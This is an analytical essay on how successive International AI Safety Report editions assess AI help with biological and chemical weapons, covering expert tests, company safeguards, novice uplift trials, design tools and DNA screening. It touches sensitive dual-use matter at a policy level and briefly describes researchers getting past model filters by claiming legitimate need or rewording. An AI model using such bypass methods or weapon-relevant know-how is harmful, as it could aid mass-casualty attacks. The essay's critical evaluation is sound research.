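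Making a weapon takes practical work as well as a plan, and the o1 tests didn't measure the practical work. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying out a sound plan successfully. Its overall chance is 0.5%. A perfect AI planner would double that to 1%, which would be a serious increase in the chance of a catastrophe, but the difficulty of the practical work would keep it from rising further.

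The phrase "growing evidence" was reasonable for what AI could do on paper, but premature for what novices could do with it.

### Expert scores on laboratory problems

Much of the skill of laboratory work is working out why an experiment failed. People usually learn this "tacit knowledge" through practice, and it is hard to find in books. Several experts had argued that the need for it would protect the world from badly trained attackers, no matter how good chatbots became at explaining textbooks.

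The *Virology Capabilities Test*, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, challenged that argument. Its questions are about solving practical problems in virology, and many include images. OpenAI's o3 model, the successor to o1, answered 43.8% correctly and outperformed 94% of the virologists, who averaged 22.1% with internet access on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Bengio and colleagues feature this result prominently in the 2026 edition and report that leading models now match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge.

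The result is impressive, and it weakens the claim that only years of laboratory work can teach this kind of knowledge. But a model that scores 43.8% still gets most of the questions wrong. An expert can often recognise bad advice and ask again, while a novice may follow it for a week before finding out. People in a real laboratory must also notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately, whereas the test questions already describe the problem. Video and audio help could make this easier. The 2026 edition reports that models can already give such help, which the interim edition had described as an untested possibility.

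### The safeguard decisions of 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits the company to stronger protections when a model reaches one. Between May and August 2025, all three added protections to new models.

| Company and model | Threshold in its framework | Reason for adding safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training | Tests did not establish that the model had reached the threshold, but further tests might |
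| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | No definitive evidence that the models had reached it, so the company took precautions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Significant help that greatly increases a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties | The model's knowledge triggered an early warning, which comes before the threshold |

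None of the three companies announced that its model had crossed the threshold. In the 2026 key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that "multiple" companies could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. This description fits Anthropic and OpenAI exactly. It fits Google DeepMind less well, because an early warning is a positive finding that a model has reached a lower level of capability, rather than an inconclusive test result.

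A "novice" in these frameworks is also more capable than the word suggests. Anthropic gives a science or engineering degree as an example of basic technical training, and OpenAI's definition requires some relevant technical background. A model that could help such people might still be useless to someone with no technical training.

Anthropic's decision was supported by a trial described in its report on Claude Opus 4. Participants wrote plans for tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%. Bengio and colleagues call this a "real-world uplift study" and describe the help as substantial, but report that earlier studies found little or no effect.

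Better models are the most likely reason for the sharp contrast with 2024. But "real-world" overstates what the trial tested, because participants only wrote plans. Anthropic designed and ran the trial on its own product, without the protections that ordinary users would face. Removing those protections is the right way to measure a capability, but it overstates the help available from the public version.

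### From "cannot rule out" to "treat as possible"

The companies couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous, and they reasoned that the possible harm was so great that they should act as if it might be. This is a sensible rule for making decisions. If a filter costs little and an engineered epidemic could kill thousands of people, a company may want the filter even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model would help someone cause one.

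For the same reason, the decision is weak evidence of how likely the danger was. A company could have added the same filters whether it thought the danger likely or remote. Withholding a model from sale would have been stronger evidence, because it would have cost the company much more.

Failure to rule out a danger is evidence of that danger only if the tests would normally clear a harmless model. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a new model can give novices meaningful help. The tests never clear a dangerous model, but they also fail to clear half of the harmless ones. If they fail to clear this model, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 10% to 18%. If the tests instead failed to clear 95% of harmless models, the chance would rise only to 10.5%.

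AI tests have become less useful for ruling out biological risks. A low score on a virology quiz was fairly good evidence that a model couldn't help much. Once every leading model scores highly, the quiz can't be used to rule out risk from any of them, even those whose knowledge would make no difference in practice. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* anticipated this problem, noting that rapid progress on such tests made it increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks from upcoming models.

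High scores, better plans and Anthropic's trial did make a real danger more plausible than it had been in 2024. But the three decisions shouldn't count as independent warnings, because the companies use similar tests and read each other's frameworks. In their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "could soon" assist people who wanted to develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested". The shorter statement in the 2026 key developments omits this caveat.

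### How much the safeguards help

The new protections include filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block exchanges about weapons. Anthropic also tightened its internal security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without the filters.

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past some filters by saying they needed information for legitimate work, or by using other terms. Their November 2025 update gives success rates for prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's protections. Attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. This figure doesn't come from tests of questions about weapons, which companies may guard more closely, but it is a reason not to assume that a filter will always work.

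Open-weight models are the bigger gap in these safeguards. According to the same update, they were less than a year behind the best closed models. If Claude Opus 4 could help a novice, a comparable model without company filters might be available within about a year, so the safeguards of 2025 would mainly have delayed the risk. The update also cites early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data is better at preventing complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than simple ones, such as producing offensive text.

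### Biological design tools and AI-written genomes

Chatbots might help more people reach the level of today's biologists, but a separate worry is that specialised AI could let biologists do more than they can now. These tools learn from biological data, such as protein and DNA sequences, and can predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo can design proteins that attach to their targets up to 300 times more strongly than existing alternatives. Stronger binding could make medicines effective at lower doses, but it could also help someone design a poison.

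Other tools predict how viruses will change. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes EVEscape, which predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Vaccine makers could use such forecasts to prepare for new variants, while an attacker might use them to look for a virus that existing immunity wouldn't stop.

In 2025, researchers went from designing single proteins to designing a whole virus. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the first time generative AI had designed an entire genome, but note that the virus infects bacteria, not people. Most of the designs failed, and the researchers found the ones that worked by building and testing them in a laboratory. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can write a working genome for a small and well-studied virus. A virus that causes disease in people has to do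 much more, including surviving an immune system and spreading between people, and success with bacteria doesn't show that AI can design for that.

The 2026 edition also states that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than natural ones. Nobody can responsibly make such a pathogen to confirm this, so the claim presumably rests on predictions.

Access to these tools is harder to control than access to chatbots. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools was therefore both risky and free for anyone to use. The 61.5% may be based on very few tools, since 8 out of 13 would give the same figure. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11, had any safeguards.

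Developers of some biological models have tried leaving data on dangerous viruses out of the training set. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that other scientists later added such data back for beneficial purposes. Content filters are also hard to write for these tools, because a protein that would make a good medicine may look much like a harmful one.

Until recently, only specialists could use these design tools. AI agents can now operate some of them for people who describe what they want in ordinary language, which connects the two worries. The 2026 edition finds little research on how much this helps novices. In 2024, Bengio expected that people would still need technical expertise to use the results.

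### Screening DNA orders

A biological design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check each order against a list of known biological hazards before filling it. This screening works whichever AI model the customer has used.

AI could weaken screening in two ways. A chatbot could advise a customer on how to avoid the checks, and a design tool could produce a sequence that behaves like a known hazard without resembling it. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which some screening software missed a large proportion of these sequences, but updated software could catch about 97% of them.

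This is one of the more encouraging results in the biological sections, because defenders found the weakness and largely repaired it. The remaining 3% matters less than it may seem, since many AI designs don't function as intended when made. A more serious weakness is that some suppliers don't use any such software, so improving it doesn't address the risk from them.

### Materials and hands-on skill

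The strongest argument against alarm is that lack of information was never the main obstacle. A would-be attacker also needs equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out delicate procedures, and then has to produce enough of the agent, keep it stable and spread it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that state weapons programmes have failed at these later stages. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed.

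Past attempts are a good guide to how hard the work was, but AI could change some of the causes of failure. If the cult failed partly because nobody could tell what was going wrong, an AI system with a virologist's knowledge might have helped. AI can't supply missing equipment, though, and its advice is of limited use to someone with poor laboratory skills.

Automation could eventually remove part of that obstacle. Bengio and colleagues report in their October update that cloud laboratories can shorten some experiments from months to hours. In the January edition, they cite an automated laboratory that completed 20 rounds of design improvement in two months, compared with six to twelve months by hand. Such systems are expensive and still break down. Work with living things is also harder to automate than chemistry, and a commercial laboratory has staff who might notice a suspicious request.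 For now, automation probably helps well-funded researchers more than an isolated novice.

The disagreement is therefore partly about who is likely to attack. A trained biologist needs little help with technique but might use AI to work faster or attempt something more ambitious. A novice has more to learn and would fail at more stages. Novices far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in a novice's chance of success could matter. The 2026 edition leaves open which group gains more.

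### What secrecy and the law conceal

Better experiments could settle some of these questions, but researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. If the substitute is easier than the real task, the test will exaggerate the danger. The test may also miss a danger if the substitute leaves out a step that AI is particularly good at.

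Bengio and colleagues explain that publishing a study could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and that the results may help attackers. Companies therefore withhold some findings. For instance, OpenAI's o1 scored 100% and 80% on simulated tasks in the mass production and delivery of weapons, but the company did not publish enough about the tests for outsiders to judge how realistic they were.

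Governments hold other evidence that the report can't use. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to make biological weapons and where they got stuck. That would help show whether AI addresses an obstacle that matters, because even excellent planning advice is little use to a group that already has a plan but can't obtain materials. The secret evidence might be more or less alarming than the public evidence, so its existence is a good reason to be less confident in the estimate, but not to raise or lower it.

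### Laboratory trials with novices in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had jointly funded a further study of novices, but the results were not yet available when the 2026 edition went to press. Results from a large laboratory trial appeared the same month as the edition. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they attempted harmless practical tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus.

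AI made no significant difference to the main result, the share of people who completed the core series of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The people with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%). The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

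A second experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on computer-based problems and found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores.

The two trials support part of the earlier rise in concern. AI clearly helps novices with knowledge and analysis, as the January 2025 edition suggested on weaker evidence. By mid-2025 it had not given them the practical skill of a trained biologist, so people who saw laboratory work as the main barrier were largely right about the models of that time. The results are also consistent with the companies' more cautious claim, because a range that extends to 2.62 doesn't rule out meaningful help.

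The laboratory trial was far bigger than the studies of 2024 but still too small to settle its main question. Among people without AI, 6.6% succeeded. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in success. Trials of that size are slow and expensive, and models improve in the meantime. The models these novices used were more than six months old when the results came out.

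## Chemical weapons: left out in 2024, then paired with biology

Chemical weapons harm people with toxic substances rather than infection. The May 2024 edition did not assess chemical weapons, but the January 2025 edition named them alongside biological weapons in a section title. The report's evidence on chemical weapons changed much less than the new title suggests, because most of the new test results were about biology.

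### What the interim edition left out

In one sentence, Bengio attributed the omission to "insufficient scientific work" on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. This doesn't mean he thought the risks were small. The same section does mention AI tools that can generate plausible new toxic molecules, and language models that can use specialised chemistry software and instruct laboratory robots. According to the section, parts of chemical synthesis (making a substance from simpler ones) can already be automated.

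Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, had also been following the subject for years. In 2012 they noted the growth of chemical databases, and in June 2022 they held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry, according to the OPCW's report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

"Insufficient" therefore makes most sense as a comment on studies that compare what people write with and without AI. Bengio cited two of these for biology but none for chemistry. By that standard it was defensible to leave chemical weapons out, but the January 2025 edition included them without citing such a study for chemistry either.

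### How chemistry entered the title

The *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because of the "relative ease of obtaining necessary materials" and because related information is widely available. Both reasons applied equally in May 2024, and the report doesn't say what had changed since then. It then says that biological weapons had "taken centre stage" at AI safety summits as a result, although the reasons it gives also cover chemical weapons.

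A chart in the section has a similar problem. Its heading mentions "biological and chemical weapons tasks", but of its 11 measures, six are tests on biological weapons, four are about how proteins bind to other molecules, and one is about virus mutations. Only one has a clear link to chemical weapons. It measures how accurately AI predicts the way proteins bind to small molecules, and the score rose from 42% to 90% during 2024. The result is relevant because medicines and chemical weapons can both work through such binding, but it doesn't show that AI can help anyone make a weapon.

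It makes sense to discuss biology and chemistry together because they overlap. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, belong to both fields, and tools such as AlphaFold 3 can model chemicals as well as proteins and DNA. But an AI model's results on a test about viruses are still weak evidence of what it can do in chemistry.

### Why nuclear and radiological weapons stayed out

The same edition considers AI less likely to expand access to nuclear and radiological weapons, mainly because the materials are hard to obtain, but it gives no source for this comparison. The argument is strong in the case of nuclear bombs, because few countries can produce the key ingredients. It is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because hospitals and factories also use radioactive sources. The edition doesn't treat the two separately.

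Dependence on materials is also a matter of degree. Zarka (2026) points out in *Revolution or Evolution*, a guide for diplomats, that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have all traditionally relied on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. The argument is also about who can get a weapon, so it has little relevance to governments that already have the materials and might use AI to improve their weapon designs.

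The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that critical errors or a loss of control could become more likely if governments let AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Under the report's definitions, such an error is a malfunction rather than malicious use. The 2026 section on biological and chemical risks mentions the radiological and nuclear fields only when it describes Anthropic's safety policy.

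### A drug-design tool turned towards toxicity

The best-known chemical evidence is a 2022 experiment by Urbina and colleagues with a commercial AI model for discovering drugs. Developers of such tools usually want to avoid toxic molecules, but the researchers adjusted the model to look for them. According to the OPCW, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that this required only "trivial modifications".

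The experiment is good evidence that a tool built for medicine can be used for harm, but much weaker evidence that an attack has become easier. The toxicity was only predicted, and some of the molecules may be unstable or impossible to make. People have also known of lethal chemicals for more than a century, so a terrorist group has little need for new ones, though a government hoping to evade inspectors might have more use for them.

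The model was also a specialised tool, not a chatbot that a novice could question. The experiment was already two years old when the interim edition came out, so it can't be the reason the report began to cover chemical weapons in January 2025.

### AI that plans and runs chemistry experiments

More recent progress has come from AI that helps chemists make substances. In 2025 a working group of 15 experts examined this for the OPCW. It notes that making chemical weapons has historically taken a lot of practical experience, especially in working out why a reaction failed and in producing larger amounts. Attackers also needed controlled materials and specialised equipment. AI tools can now help with planning by suggesting how to make a given molecule, and some suppliers barely check who is using them. The group concludes that such tools can lower the barriers to planning, but it doesn't claim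 that they remove the need for materials and equipment.

Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for practical skill. A RAND study cited by the OPCW identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. Monitoring purchases is less likely to catch a customer who never buys chemicals or equipment, but a cloud laboratory can record every instruction, which a private laboratory might not do. The group found that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research.

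The working group's report came out in March 2026, a month after the 2026 edition. It is the most detailed assessment of AI and chemical weapons among the sources discussed here, but its account of synthesis draws on published research, not new experiments. The OPCW also has some stake in the subject being seen as important, since the group recommends that it hire AI specialists. Even so, the group concludes only that people could misuse AI tools to design toxic chemicals with less time and expertise, and it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

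### Which claims rest on chemical evidence

The table separates the chemical and biological evidence for six claims in the full editions.

| Claim about AI | Chemical evidence | Biological evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writes better weapon plans than experts (2025) | None described | Ratings of o1's plans |
| Helps people get round controls on materials (2025) | Can help identify other ways to make some weapons | Can suggest ways to avoid DNA screening |
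| Can design more harmful agents (2025 and 2026) | The drug-design experiment | Protein design and virus prediction |
| Can direct laboratory work (2024 and 2025) | Language models that instructed laboratory robots | An automated laboratory that refined designs |
| Solves laboratory problems better than most experts (2026) | None described | The *Virology Capabilities Test* |
| Helps novices more than the internet does (2026) | None described | Anthropic's planning trial |

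Chemical evidence supports three of the six claims, all of them about what AI tools can suggest, design or automate. The comparisons with human experts and the trial with novices cover only biology. The caption of a chart in the 2026 edition links its test scores to both biological and chemical weapons, but the claim of expert-level performance in the section's key points covers only knowledge about biological weapons.

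Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that chemical evaluations have received "relatively less attention" than biological ones. This caveat appears under evidence gaps near the end of the section, but not in the executive summary, which covers both kinds of weapon.

This gap would be easier to fill than some others. The 2026 edition mentions synthesising pharmaceuticals as a harmless substitute for work on weapons. Researchers could ask novices to make an ordinary medicine, some with AI and some with only the internet, and compare the results. The edition reports no such trial.

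### Borrowing evidence from the other field

An article in TIME argues that companies and researchers focus too much on the threat of a lone terrorist with a virus. It calls pandemic risks "not an adequate proxy" for other threats, because the technical steps for making chemical weapons are different. This is a fair criticism of any claim that a high virology score shows a chemical risk. A model that does badly on virology could also still be good at chemistry.

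People also use chemical evidence to support claims about biology. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes the idea that only hands-on experience can teach the skills needed for a biological weapon. One of its cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, years before ChatGPT existed. If written instructions were enough for him, better instructions from AI might help others. But his success also suggests that some determined people can learn difficult chemistry without AI, and it doesn't show that growing a virus is as easy to learn.

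### What the pairing hides

Chemical and biological weapons differ in likelihood and severity, so an assessment that combines them is hard to rank. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, but the cult killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That record suggests a small group is more likely to succeed with chemical weapons. A contagious virus could do far more damage because it multiplies and spreads from person to person, while a chemical attack can harm only the people exposed to the chemical. It is therefore hard to judge chemical weapons by the casualties an epidemic could cause, or to estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic from past chemical attacks.

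The *International AI Safety Report* described part of this problem in January 2025, warning that risk assessments often focus on events such as pandemics and overlook the spread of chemical weapons and toxins. But in their October update, Bengio and colleagues titled the section "Biological risk" and included no chemical test results in it. They mentioned AI's help with chemical research only in the chapter on capabilities.

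Pairing chemical weapons with biological ones also affects the discussion of solutions. The wider defences in the 2026 section include DNA screening, disease surveillance, vaccines and new antiviral drugs. These could limit an epidemic but would do almost nothing against a chemical attack. Defences against chemical weapons include international inspections and lists of controlled substances. The OPCW suggests using AI to find dangerous chemicals that the lists miss. It also suggests checking users' identities and testing models for dangerous abilities before release, ideas it takes partly from work on biological AI.

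The safeguards companies added in 2025 are broader than the tests behind them, and some extend to all CBRN knowledge. This is sensible, since a filter that blocks questions about viruses can also block questions about poisons, but a broad filter isn't evidence that each danger it covers has grown. The 2026 key developments name only biological weapons, which understates what the safeguards cover but matches the evidence better than the summary does.
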